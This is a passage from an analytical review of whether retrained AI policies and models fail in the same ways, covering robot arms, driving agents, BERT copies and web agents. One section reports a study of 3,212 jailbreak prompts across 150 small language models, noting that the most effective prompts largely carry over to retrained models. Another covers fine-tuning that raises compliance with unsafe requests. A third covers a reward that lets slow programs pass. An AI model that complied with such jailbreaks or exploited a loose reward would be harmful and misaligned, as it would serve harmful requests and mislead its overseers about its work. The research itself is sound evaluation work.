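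Brown and Young offer some of the best evidence that a recipe largely shapes an agent's preferences, even though they trained only one agent per recipe. Their 298 agents learned to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, some in two stages with a different target in each. Brown and Young first tested whether preferences were coherent in agents trained without distracting objects. They scored each object for each agent and predicted that the agent would usually choose the higher-scoring object in a pair. The prediction was right for about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, so most agents seem to have fairly consistent targets.

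They then predicted these preferences from the recipe alone. Their model assigns a value to each shape and colour and simulates how training would change those values, using the same 57 fitted numbers for all agents. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages better than several simpler models did. Because the predictions didn't use the seed, they should have failed if seeds had determined most of the preferences.

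The remaining errors reflect both differences between seeds and flaws in the model, so they don't show how much the seed matters. Brown and Young argue that their many related recipes partly make up for the lack of repeats. They also found that shape influenced their agents more than colour, whereas Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced most of the behaviour they saw to colour channels.

The training colours may explain part of the difference. Brown and Young used red, blue and black targets. Red and blue each occupy a single channel, so their agents never faced the choice between two channels that a yellow line creates, which could make them more consistent across seeds. But the 100 agents trained to reach a red line also had a single-channel target, and they still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Brown and Young trained one seed per recipe, so they would have seen only one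 of these two outcomes.

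## Robot policies retrained and retested

A physical robot usually needs someone to reset the scene after every test episode, while a simulated maze agent can run through a thousand levels unattended. Few robot studies therefore test several training seeds, and even fewer report how each one failed. Simon Cowling's *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* does both. In its task, a low-cost robot arm had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket, with two red balls on the table as distractions.

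Cowling trained the policies to imitate one operator, who steered the arm through the task 225 times. The policies learned to predict the operator's movements from two camera images and the arm's joint positions. Two of the four designs, ACT and Diffusion Policy, learned the task largely from scratch. The other two, SmolVLA and π0.5, started from models pretrained on data from other robots. Cowling trained the policies on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations, with up to four seeds for each amount. Policies trained on the same number of demonstrations saw the same ones. The seed changed only the order of the data, the noise used in training and, for ACT and Diffusion Policy, the initial weights.

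Each test block had ten episodes of up to 30 seconds, one for each of ten fixed arrangements of the balls. In most blocks, the room was about half as bright as during the demonstrations, so the policies also faced a distribution shift. The study covers 1,340 episodes.

### Four stages and six outcomes

Cowling divided each episode into four stages: the arm starts moving, the gripper closes with the ball between its jaws, the gripper holds the ball for at least two seconds, and the ball lands in the basket. The study's outcome classes partly follow these stages.

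| Outcome | What happened | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The ball reached the basket in time | 463 |
| Failure to start | The arm never really moved | 282 |
| Location failure | The gripper closed, but never on the ball | 259 |
| Grip failure | The gripper closed on the ball, then lost it | 161 |
| Collision | The arm knocked the ball away or hit something else | 127 |
| Other | For example, the arm picked up a red ball or started too late | 48 |

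The operator knew which policy was running when scoring the episodes, which could have biased the labels. Cowling therefore checked every label against the joint data and video to see whether the arm had moved, whether the ball had ever been between the jaws, and whether it was still on the table at the end. This led to 27 corrections. Sixteen successes became failures, six failures became successes, and five failures changed category. Ten of the corrections were needed because the operator had mixed up neighbouring rows on the scoring sheet.

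Failure to start is the most reliable of the failure labels. Cowling counted an arm as started if any joint turned at least 60°. In the arms that failed to start, every joint turned less than 47°, while in all the others at least one joint turned more than 108°. The distinction between location and grip failures is less certain because it relies on a program that finds the ball by its colour, and no one has yet checked a sample of the program's results by eye.

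### One policy tested twice

To see how much results vary without retraining, Cowling ran 12 pairs of blocks, using the same checkpoint for both blocks in a pair. The number of successes in the two blocks differed by an average of 2.0 out of 10. Of the 120 placements, 40 changed from success to failure or the reverse.

If a policy succeeds with probability *p* on every placement, independently each time, the outcome changes between two episodes with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Using each pair's average success rate for *p* gives 44 expected changes, compared with 40 observed, so the policies were barely more consistent than chance (κ = 1 − 40/44, or about 0.09). One episode per placement therefore can't show whether two seeds fail on the same cases.

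Some of this noise comes from the physical setup, but simulation doesn't remove all of it. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that success rates still fluctuated by 2–3% when the researchers repeated 100 trials per episode under identical simulated conditions, because the policy samples its actions.

With ten episodes each, two policies must differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so Cowling's experiment can detect only very large differences between seeds.

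### SmolVLA seeds that freeze

SmolVLA trained on 200 demonstrations showed such a difference. Cowling tested each of its four seeds in one block.

| Seed | Never started | Started but failed | Succeeded | Share of failures that were failures to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 of 9 |
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 7 of 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 of 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 0 of 3 |

An evaluator who trained only seed 1 would conclude that this recipe fails by freezing, while one who trained only seed 3 might not list freezing at all. The four policies' start rates differ by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.001). Counted per episode, the between-run correlation ρ for failure to start is 0.39; it would average about 0.08 if the policies had the same rate. Four seeds are too few for a precise estimate, and seed 3, which started in all ten of its episodes, could still have a true freezing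 rate of one in four.

Once the arm started, the four seeds succeeded in 1 of 2, 3 of 3, 4 of 6 and 7 of 10 episodes, with no detectable difference (p = 0.75). However, two of the seeds had only two or three such episodes, which is very little evidence about a policy, so the seeds could still differ in how well they grasp the ball.

The results for 50 demonstrations suggest that policies trained with different seeds sometimes fail in different ways even when their success rates match. Seeds 0 and 2 both succeeded three times out of ten, but seed 0 failed to start once and failed after starting six times, while seed 2 failed to start five times and failed after starting twice. With only seven failures each, this difference could still be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1).

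The SmolVLA seeds shared the same demonstrations and pretrained weights, so if the difference at 200 demonstrations is real, data order and training noise were enough to produce it. Cowling did not retest any SmolVLA policy in the same light, so a change in the room between blocks could also explain the difference. Lighting itself is an unlikely cause, because in a separate comparison of five SmolVLA policies, the arm started in 36 of 50 episodes in bright light and 32 of 50 in dim light.

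The time limit also affects which arms count as "never started." When SmolVLA did start, it took a median of 3.6 seconds, compared with 1.1 for ACT, and one in ten of its starts came after 16 seconds. Some of the arms counted as never starting might have moved if the episode had lasted longer.

### Why validation missed the difference

Developers usually compare policies by their error on demonstrations kept out of training. A follow-up study, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026), reports this error for the same policies on 25 such demonstrations. In a physical example of underspecification, the errors of the four SmolVLA seeds differed by only about 1%, although the seeds had started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten episodes.

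The error does not reflect failures to start because the operator always moved eventually, so no demonstration contains an arm that stays still for 30 seconds. The closest frames are those before the operator moves, where the correct prediction is to hold still. A policy that tends to freeze has low error on these frames, and its error on other frames is no higher.

Among SmolVLA episodes in which the arm started, lower error was associated with higher success (rank correlation −0.81). But the policies compared were trained on different amounts of data, and more data improved both measures. Among policies trained on the same amount, error did not predict which seeds performed better. Cowling recommends reporting failures to start separately from success in episodes where the arm started.

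*Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026) reports a single SmolVLA run trained on 45 demonstrations of picking up tape with the same type of arm. The policy succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, and both failures occurred at the grasp. It never froze, perhaps because the task and demonstrations were different. But one of Cowling's four seeds trained on 50 demonstrations also started every time, so the result could equally reflect a lucky seed.

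### Policies whose seeds look alike

ACT never failed to start. How it failed depended largely on the number of training demonstrations. With 12 demonstrations, it usually closed its gripper in the wrong place. With 25 or 50, it often reached the ball and then lost its grip. With 100 or 200, it reached the ball in 119 of 120 episodes and delivered it in most of them.

The four ACT seeds were hard to tell apart at any given amount of data. The only nominally significant difference was at 100 demonstrations, where seed 0 succeeded seven times and the others ten times each (p = 0.049). *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* makes 20 such comparisons across its policies, so one result this extreme is expected by chance. Seed 0 also had the fewest successes overall, 19 of 50 compared with 27 or 28 for each of the others. It gave ACT the same initial weights at every amount of data, so poor initial weights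 could have hurt its results throughout, but Cowling noticed the pattern only after seeing the results and does not claim that it is real.

The π0.5 policies also showed no detectable differences between seeds, but changing the training recipe had a large effect. The gripper reached the ball in 39 of 110 episodes when Cowling trained only small add-on matrices amounting to 0.07% of the model's weights, and in 177 of 200 when Cowling trained all of the part that produces actions. With the second method, most of the remaining failures came from losing the ball or knocking it away.

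Diffusion Policy was the least repeatable. At 100 demonstrations, seed 1 succeeded in 6 of 10 episodes, while seed 3 succeeded in none of 20 over two blocks. Both policies were trained on demonstrations without the idle opening frames, and both moved in every episode. Both usually missed their first grasp, but seed 1 often corrected its miss and reached the ball in 7 of 10 episodes, compared with 2 of 20 for seed 3. A taxonomy that recorded only the first mistake would have hidden this difference by putting most episodes from both policies in the same category.

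At 200 demonstrations, seed 3 initially succeeded seven times and seed 1 three times. Six days later, the same checkpoint of seed 3 succeeded only twice. Results from repeat blocks of Diffusion Policy varied about twice as much as expected if episodes were independent, although this could be chance (p = 0.07). Two seeds and a few blocks are not enough to separate the effect of retraining from changes between sessions, so the difference in recovery is less certain than it would seem from the 20 failures alone.

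### Removing the idle opening frames

Each demonstration began with the operator idle, typically for 2.8 seconds. Diffusion Policy trained on these recordings failed to start in 106 of 110 episodes. After Cowling cut the idle frames and trained new policies with the same settings, they failed to start in 15 of 150 episodes, nine of which came from policies trained on 12 demonstrations. The share of all failures that were failures to start fell from 99% to 15%. Most of the new policies' failures occurred before the gripper reached the ball.

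The simplest explanation is that the policy learned from the opening frames to stay at the starting position. Its commands support this, because they kept the arm near that position throughout the failed episodes. The failure is therefore closer in origin to a shortcut, even though a frozen arm looks as if it has lost direction. The policy competently repeats what was correct in training whenever the arm was in that position.

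Cowling tested the trimmed and untrimmed policies on different days, so a change in the equipment could have produced the improvement. To check this, Cowling retrained one policy on the untrimmed recordings and tested it alongside the new ones. That policy failed to start in 9 of 10 episodes, so a change in the equipment is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Cowling also tested two policies retrained on the untrimmed recordings, using a running average of their weights from training. They failed to start in 8 of 20 episodes, compared with 27 of 30 for the original policies with the same seeds and data. Averaging made no measurable difference to π0.5 or to the Diffusion Policy trained on trimmed recordings, so the lower failure rate may reflect variation between runs. If so, idle frames make freezing possible in Diffusion Policy but don't determine how often it occurs.

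ACT and π0.5 learned from the same untrimmed recordings and started moving in all 610 of their episodes, so the frames alone don't determine which designs freeze either. One possible reason for the difference is how far ahead each policy predicts. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict about 1.6 seconds of movement, so at the start of most demonstrations their entire target is to stay still. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds, which usually includes the first movement. But π0.5 predicts no further ahead than SmolVLA and never froze, so this can't be the whole explanation.

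The experiment is good evidence that a choice in the training recipe largely created a failure category for Diffusion Policy. The evidence is less direct for SmolVLA, because Cowling never retrained it on trimmed recordings. The idle frames probably made freezing possible in SmolVLA too, while the individual run affected how often it froze.

These results come from one task on one arm, and Cowling tested only the final checkpoint of each run, so an earlier one might have frozen more or less often. Cowling also did not correct for multiple comparisons. The p-value of 0.001 for SmolVLA's starts would remain significant after a correction for 20 tests, but the weaker differences between its seeds at 50 demonstrations would not.

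### Driving policies that crash or stop

A similar split between seeds appeared earlier in simulated driving. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to imitate an expert driver and tested it in dense traffic, in a new town and new weather. Of two models that differed only in their training seed, one was much more likely to hit other vehicles, often from behind. The other completed more routes but ran out of time more often, because it tended to stop even when there was no danger.

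The category "stops and never restarts" also has a plausible cause in the training data. A car waiting at a red light is nearly always still waiting a moment later, so a policy can learn that a stationary car should stay stationary. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. They counted every failed episode in which the car stood still for at least the last eight seconds, and found that the problem became more common with more training data. As with the robot arm, the data appear to make the failure more likely, though some runs show it more than others.

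The two driving models are an illustration, and two runs are too few to show how common each type is. The researchers also trained 12 models with each of two recipes to measure how much success varied. When part of the network started from pretrained weights, the reported variation fell from 23% to 4% in an empty town, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic. The sizes are hard to interpret because the researchers call these figures variances but also describe them as changes in the success rate. Still, the contrast suggests that pretraining stabilizes easy driving more than hard driving.

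Recent driving studies often train policies from several seeds without showing how each policy fails. *MOVER* (2026) gives driving scores for three seeds but counts types of failure only for seed 0, whose policy ran a red light on 2 of 220 routes. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) logs collisions, lane departures and other infractions, then reports averages and standard deviations pooled over seeds and routes. A large standard deviation could therefore mean either that some policies are dangerous or that some routes are difficult.

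*PRISM* (2026) relied mainly on the distance between planned and recorded paths because collision rates varied so much between training runs. This measure makes methods easier to compare, but a failure taxonomy most needs to describe a planner's collisions.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) examines 110 red-light violations by one model and estimates that about 84% happened after the car had already crossed the stop line, as the light was changing. The researchers suspect a mismatch in the rules, because the test simulator penalizes a car that has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, while their training environment penalized only touching the line. If they are right, retraining should reproduce the failure. But an earlier system called Gigaflow had very few such violations, even though, as far as they know, it used very similar lights and rewards.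 Their three attempts at each route all tested the same trained model, so the results can't show whether retraining would reproduce the failure.

### Stable totals and missing categories

Some larger simulation studies find little difference between seeds. In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026), three training runs of one robot policy succeeded in 71.8%, 71.4% and 71.1% of 10,030 episodes under changed conditions. Chance alone would make such results vary by about half a percentage point. In *HIVE-Bench* (2026), four image encoders ranked in the same order with all three seeds, although success with the most variable encoder ranged from 28.2% to 32.3%. But both results concern overall success, not types of failure.

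*VLA-Retain* (2026) comes closer to testing failure profiles. It trained two robot models to cope with new camera angles, then measured how this affected their performance under other kinds of shift. X-VLA got worse under the other shifts with all three seeds, by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points, while OpenVLA-OFT improved with all three, by 1.2 to 3.8 points. The conditions under which a model fails may therefore be fairly stable across runs, even if the way it fails is not.

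How much the seed matters may also depend on the test conditions. Khanzada and Kwon (2026), in *Dreaming Across Towns*, trained a driving agent with five seeds and tested it in two unfamiliar simulated towns. The 95% interval for its mean success rate was 84.0–87.2% in one town and 30.5–42.7% in the other. Episodes end for specific reasons, including collisions, driving off the road and moving too slowly, so the simulator could categorize each seed's failures without a human judge.

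*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting each type of failure with a description, its frequency, and images or video. It also recommends that the evaluator answer a fixed list of yes-or-no questions during each test, such as whether the robot picked up the object. Its example compares two policies that had to put an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and the second in 14. Six of the first policy's seven failures came from problems grasping the bar or from dropping it, while the second picked it up every time and failed only by taking it to the wrong place. The two policies differed in more than their seeds, but the same kind of report would work for retrained policies.

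Kress-Gazit and colleagues also advise testing policies alternately in the same session, with an evaluator who did not record the demonstrations and doesn't know which policy is running. Cowling's operator recorded the demonstrations, evaluated the policies and knew which one was running, and the study tested its designs on different days. Results can change considerably between sessions. One of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, then in none of 8 from the same starting arrangements after they reorganized the laboratory. If they had tested a retrained policy only after the reorganization, they could easily have blamed the new seed for the failures.

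## Language models trained repeatedly by one recipe

Testing a language model requires no robot or operator, so researchers can put exactly the same questions to a hundred retrained copies. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained and tested 100 copies of BERT, which Juneja and colleagues later sorted into two clusters. Each copy answered between 83.6% and 84.8% of ordinary test pairs correctly.

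They then tested word-overlap pairs in which the subject and object change places, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. The only possible mistake is to accept the pair, so the worst copy took the shortcut every time and the best about a third of the time. An evaluator with a single copy would have found the failure that all 100 share, but could have badly misjudged how often it occurred.

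*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) divides the copies into "generalizing" models, which use grammar, and "heuristic" models, which treat a sentence almost as an unordered collection of words. It describes this as essentially the same division as Juneja and colleagues' clusters. The split was less clean than these labels suggest. Even the better cluster did worse than guessing on word-overlap pairs, so a typical "generalizing" copy still took the shortcut on most of them.

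McCoy and colleagues suggest that training favors many different solutions equally, and that copies of a model may agree more if it has a stronger inductive bias. The seed's effect also depends on the model. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. After he removed the noise due to the test set, the standard deviation of accuracy on ordinary data was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model, a tenth of that for the larger one. Retraining one model may therefore reveal little about how sensitive a similar model is to its seed.

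### 150 models with the same safety training

McCoy and colleagues started all their copies from one pretrained BERT, so their results can't show what another pretraining run would have changed. Chang and colleagues varied both pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text from a large collection, and post-training, in which it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones.

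Chang and colleagues used DataDecide, a public collection of small language models that includes three training runs on each of 25 pretraining datasets. The three runs differ in their initial weights and in the order of the data. The researchers then gave each of these 75 models the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

The researchers tested every model on 3,212 *jailbreak* prompts, which are harmful requests reworded to get past a model's safeguards, and collected 20 responses to each. An automatic judge decided whether each response was a refusal. The study therefore covers a single failure category, complying with requests the model should refuse. For each pair of models, they correlated non-refusal rates across prompts and applied Spearman's correction for sampling noise.

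Two models built on the same pretraining run correlated at 0.984 on average. Two models from different runs on the same dataset correlated at 0.811, and two models from different datasets at 0.779. This order held for all 25 datasets. Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation 5.4 times as much as then changing the dataset did.

Chang and colleagues call each dataset, with its filtering and mixing, a data recipe. A training recipe also includes the architecture and safety training, which are the same for all 150 models. The 0.779 figure therefore describes models with closely related training recipes, and models from different companies might agree less.

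The correlations can also be read as shares of variance. Suppose each model's rates are the sum of four independent parts, one common to all models and one each from the dataset, the pretraining run and post-training. The correlation between two models is then the share of variance that comes from the parts they have in common. Subtraction gives the first column below. The second column gives Chang and colleagues' own analysis of each model's overall non-refusal rate, which covers only differences between models.

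| Source of variation | Which prompts a model complies with | How often it complies overall |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all 150 models | 77.9% | Not included |
| Pretraining dataset | 3.2% | 49% |
| Pretraining run | 17.3% | 32% |
| Order of post-training examples | 1.6% | 19% |

Most of the variation between prompts is common to all the models, so if one model complies with a prompt, the others are usually fairly likely to comply too. The pretraining run accounts for nearly four fifths of the variation between prompts that the models don't share. The dataset affects how often a model complies far more than which prompts it complies with. It accounts for an estimated 49% of the variation in how often models comply, but this estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70%.

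The between-run correlation ρ would reflect little of this. A model's overall rate typically differs from the average for its dataset by 3.44 percentage points. With a mean rate of 52.8%, ρ is only about 0.005 for models trained on the same dataset, so an evaluator who compared only the totals would conclude that the runs were almost interchangeable.

Even a small difference in totals can mislead someone comparing datasets, because the datasets' averages have a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. When Chang and colleagues compared one model from each of two datasets, the order contradicted the datasets' six-model averages 23.4% of the time. Using three pretraining runs per dataset instead of one reduced the typical error from 3.44 points to 1.99.

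### What carries over to another pretraining run

The difference between runs is easier to see on individual prompts. Of the prompts that one model complies with at least 90% of the time, another model from the same pretraining run also reaches that level on 75.0%, a model from a different run on the same dataset on 60.9%, and a model from a different dataset on 58.7%. The 75.0% figure is the right baseline for the other two. It is well below 100% because the threshold is strict and each compliance rate comes from only 20 responses.

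The most effective prompts carry over better between training runs. For each model, Chang and colleagues picked the 10% of prompts it complied with most often. They used half of its responses to pick the prompts and the other half to measure its compliance rate, so that chance would not inflate that rate. A model from another run on the same dataset complied 93.1% as often on these prompts. Someone who wants prompts that a retrained model will usually comply with can therefore reuse many of the old ones.

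Rankings carry over less well. Some of the prompts combine one of 300 requests with one of 91 templates, so the templates can be ranked by success rate. The top template stayed on top in 67% of comparisons between models from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of comparisons between runs on the same dataset. This is partly because some templates had similar success rates. But even when one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points, the order was reversed 25.3% of the time in a model from a different run, compared with 2.2% in a model from the same run.

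The pattern of rates is distinctive enough to identify a run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs as a reference and matched the other model from each run to the reference it correlated with best. All 75 matches were correct, and with only 50 randomly chosen prompts, 98% still were. When they tried to identify the dataset of a model from an unfamiliar run, they succeeded in 24 of 50 cases (48%), compared with the 4% expected from guessing. The dataset therefore also affects the pattern, but less distinctively than the run does.

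### Repeating a run with its own seed

Models from the same pretraining run might agree only because they share a seed. To check, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more, from the same initial weights and with the data in the same order. If the shared seed explained the agreement, the three runs should correlate about as strongly as two post-trained copies of one run, which correlate at 0.985 on this dataset. Instead, their average correlation was 0.844, not far above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds.

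The two reruns used the same GPUs and code as each other and still correlated at only 0.851, so different hardware and software do not explain the gap. In a separate test, the weights of supposedly identical runs differed by a few parts in a million after the first training step. By the end of pretraining, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as the weights of a model trained with another seed.

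The Breakout agents in the first section diverged because a changed action led to different training data. These language models learned from a fixed dataset, so rounding differences can evidently grow into different failures even when a model's behavior doesn't affect its training data. Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order made no detectable difference either. The correlation was 0.822 in each case and 0.823 for runs that shared neither.

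Post-training was much more repeatable. When the researchers post-trained twelve models again, with the examples in the same order but the work divided differently among the GPUs, the new models correlated with the originals at 0.9999 on average. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that small disturbances matter less later in training, since post-training is far shorter than pretraining and starts from already trained weights.

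The reruns cover only one pretrained model on one dataset, and their margins of error account only for the choice of prompts. Even so, developers who want to keep the policy they evaluated have to save its weights, because retraining with the same seed and code may produce a model that fails on different prompts.

### The judge's errors and the size of the models

The automatic judge counted far too many responses as compliance. In a sample of 383 responses from the 150 models, it labelled 54.9% as non-refusals, while two of the researchers, who could not see its labels, judged only 29.7% compliant. It flagged 97.7% of the responses they considered compliant, but they agreed with only 52.8% of its non-refusal labels. Adjusting for these errors lowers the average compliance rate from 52.8% to 27.8%.

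The difference between runs also appears in the hand-labelled responses from four models, where repeated errors by the judge could not have created it. By those labels, models from the same run correlated at 0.635 and models from different runs at 0.479. These values are lower than the main results because they are based on three responses per prompt and have no noise correction.

The gap between runs was 0.156 when measured by hand (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294) and 0.203 when measured by the judge on the same responses. The judge may therefore have enlarged the gap, but it didn't create it. The size of the judge's contribution is uncertain, with an interval from −0.060 to 0.157.

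All the models are also small. The difference between sharing a pretraining run and sharing only a dataset was 0.204 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. It shows no sign of vanishing, but this range of sizes is too narrow to predict what happens in models hundreds of times larger. Repeating the study on larger models would take a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters, using about 15,000 GPU-hours for each. They did vary the safety data, and on one dataset a second set of safety examples gave almost the same difference, 0.178 compared with 0.175.

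### Harmfulness after ordinary fine-tuning

Many developers fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes, and this can weaken its safeguards even when the new data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined how much this effect depends on the seed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets, using five seeds for each combination, and saved the weights after each of five passes through the data. They measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled.

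Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in all four combinations, so a single run would usually have shown the direction of the effect, but it would have shown the size less reliably. In the most extreme case, Llama models after four passes fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

The seed does not explain all of that 9-point range, because some of it is sampling noise. If the 440 answers were independent draws, five equally harmful models would typically differ by almost 5 percentage points from lowest to highest. The range is also the widest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and number of passes.

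This result is compatible with the 0.984 correlation between Chang and colleagues' post-trained copies, because a correlation does not depend on the overall level. In their data, the order of the post-training examples accounted for 19% of the variance in totals but only about 1.6% of the variation between prompts.

The 440 requests cover 44 risk categories, with ten requests in each, but Fraser and colleagues report only the overall rate. A seed that made a model worse on financial crime and better on harassment could leave that rate unchanged. The label "fulfilled" is also broad, since a separate toxicity program gave some fulfilled responses to hate speech requests very low scores and others very high ones. One fine-tuned Llama model rebuked the user for a racist request on one attempt and wrote xenophobic remarks on another, so a difference between two models on a single prompt may not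 be caused by their seeds.

### A reward that fixes the mix of failures

The clearest evidence for stable shares comes from programming. *Correctness vs Efficiency* used reinforcement learning to train language models on competition problems, rewarding a program only if it passed a set of tests. Filtering out the large tests loosens the reward, because a program that is too slow for large inputs can still pass the small ones. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model under several versions of the reward, using three seeds for some of them, and then ran every test on the finished programs.

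| Tests used for the reward | Exceeded a time or memory limit | Wrong answer or crash |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs shorter than 1,000 characters | 17.3 ± 1.3% | 37.5 ± 0.7% |
| All tests | 8.7 ± 0.9% | 49.0 ± 3.3% |

The figures are percentages of attempts at hard problems. Of the failures in these two columns, about 32% exceeded a resource limit under the looser reward and about 15% under the stricter one. A smaller, 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Accuracy on the whole benchmark was almost identical, at 61.7% and 61.6%, so the overall score did not show the change that the reward produced.

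This stability probably arises because the reward favours the failure, making the failure structural in D'Amour and colleagues' terms. If slow programs earn full marks, every run rewards writing them. By contrast, the training data in McCoy and colleagues' experiment did not determine how far a model should rely on matching words, so this varied with the seed.

Three seeds are enough to show that the rewards have different effects, but too few to measure precisely how much runs vary. The true standard deviation could plausibly be half the reported value or several times that value.

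The labels are more objective than most because they depend on what happened when the program ran, but a program that runs out of time may also contain a bug. The researchers reran such programs with 100 times the time limit and used a language model to assess those that still didn't finish. In the models that solved problems by reasoning alone, this moved 16% and 20% of the resource-limit failures into the other category for the two rewards in the table. The order of the rewards stayed the same.

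*Correctness vs Efficiency* compares individual problems across rewards but not across seeds, so it does not test case stability under one recipe. When the researchers switched from the loosest reward to the all-tests reward, 43.7% of the problems that had exceeded a resource limit ended in a wrong answer or crash instead. Without the same comparison between two seeds of one recipe, we cannot tell how much of this turnover the new reward caused.

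These results conflict less with the jailbreak study than they seem to. Chang and colleagues also found that overall rates varied by only a few points between runs on one dataset, but the instability appeared when they looked at individual prompts.

### An agent that learns to click only in some runs

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, studied Holo3, a 35-billion-parameter agent that operates websites by looking at screenshots, then clicking and typing. They identified a characteristic failure on each of five replica websites. On a job site, the agent never clicked the filter for remote work because it wrongly treated the filter as already on. On a marketplace for freelancers, it sometimes placed the right order, then kept going and placed another.

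They trained small add-on weights to correct these failures one at a time, with five seeds per failure. They then showed the agent screenshots where the correction applied and counted how often it took the right action. Before training, it did so in at most 5% of cases.

| Correction | Mean of five runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after placing the order | 97% | 6 points |
| Click the neglected form field | 71% | 26 points |
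| Click the remote-work filter | 53% | 35 points |
| Write a headline in an empty field | 14% | 4 points |

In every run, the first failure disappeared almost completely and the last persisted. The filter failure varied between runs, with the agent clicking the filter at 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the screenshots. This gives a ρ of about 0.49, compared with the roughly 0.05 that chance alone would produce with this number of screenshots.

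An earlier draft of the paper reported 0 correct clicks in 14 and concluded that training could not fix this failure. Sahu and Pandey withdrew that claim after repeating the training. Results varied very widely between runs, and the original was probably an unlucky one.

The same language model, Claude, picked the screenshots, supplied the correct actions for training and defined success. The percentages therefore measure how well training transferred Claude's judgment, and only indirectly whether the agent completes more tasks. A second agent, Fara-7B, learned the click at 81% of the screenshots on average over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 14 points, which suggests that the instability is not a general property of clicking.

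#### Whether the runs form two clusters

Sahu and Pandey argue that outcomes for the remote-work filter fall into two groups, with about 40% of runs near 9% and the other 60% near 80%. If so, the recipe resembles recipe B, whose policies have opposite failure profiles. They base the claim of two groups on ten runs, and their main test, Hartigan's dip test, does not establish it. The test measures how far a set of values departs from a distribution with a single peak. It gave p = 0.07, which they describe as rejecting a single peak, although the usual threshold is 0.05. With five runs, p was 0.38.

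They also report that two bell curves fit the ten values much better than one. This is weaker evidence for two groups than it seems, because rates can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a single bell curve fits any widely scattered set of rates badly, whether or not the set has two peaks. The 24% rate in the earlier set of five runs also lies between the proposed groups.

Other results support a high rate of near-total failure. In a check restricted to 16 screenshots, 7 of 23 runs failed almost completely while others reached 94%. When Sahu and Pandey retrained one configuration unchanged, the rate went from 5% to 86%. Outcomes clearly vary widely, and it is plausible but not proven that they fall into two groups.

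The paper puts the chance of failure at about 30%, while the lower group's share is 40%. The two figures are probably compatible, since three of the ten runs scored below 10% and a fourth may have scored slightly above it. With only ten runs, the true chance of failure could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

#### How one batch of data hid the failures

To find out where the variation comes from, Sahu and Pandey collected three separate batches of training data by letting the original agent attempt the task again. They trained the agent on each batch with the same eight seeds, which gave 24 runs per task. For the remote-work filter, differences between batches accounted for 48% of the variance and the seed for about 10%. They attribute most of the rest to uncontrolled differences between runs. They conclude that researchers should control the data first and the seed second.

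The 10% attributed to the seed understates the effect of retraining because it includes only effects that recur across all three batches. A given seed shuffles different examples in each batch, so there is little reason to expect it to help or harm in the same way every time. Any effect a seed has in only one batch is counted in the remainder. Combining the seed and the remainder gives a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points for retraining on a fixed batch, almost the same as the 26 points between batches. Three batches are also too few to estimate the variation between batches precisely.

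The comparison with subsampling is more persuasive. Researchers often take random subsets of one batch and treat each as a new dataset, which is easier than collecting new batches. When Sahu and Pandey did this for the filter, the standard deviation fell from 36 to 18 points, and none of 24 runs scored below 10%, compared with 3 of 10 runs on independently collected data. A difference that large in the share of low-scoring runs would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

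Training on random subsets of one batch can hide how much the results depend on that batch, because every subset is drawn from the same examples. Suppose the batch includes many screenshots where the agent should click the filter. Most subsets will include enough of them for the agent to learn the click. A new batch may contain very few, and an agent trained on it may not learn the click. An evaluator who used only subsets would wrongly report that the recipe reliably removes the failure.

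The definition of "the same recipe" therefore depends on whether developers plan to reuse their data. If they plan to reuse a saved batch, its contents are part of the recipe, and only the variation between runs on that batch matters. If they plan to collect data again by the same procedure, each new batch is part of a new run.

### What each study changed and compared

The studies retrained different parts of their models, and most of them compared only how often a failure occurred.

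| Study | What differed between runs | What the runs shared | What the comparison tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | Final layer's initial weights, order of fine-tuning data | Pretrained BERT | Frequency of one shortcut |
| Chang and colleagues, pretraining | Initial weights, order of pretraining data | Dataset and safety training | Frequency of compliance; case stability |
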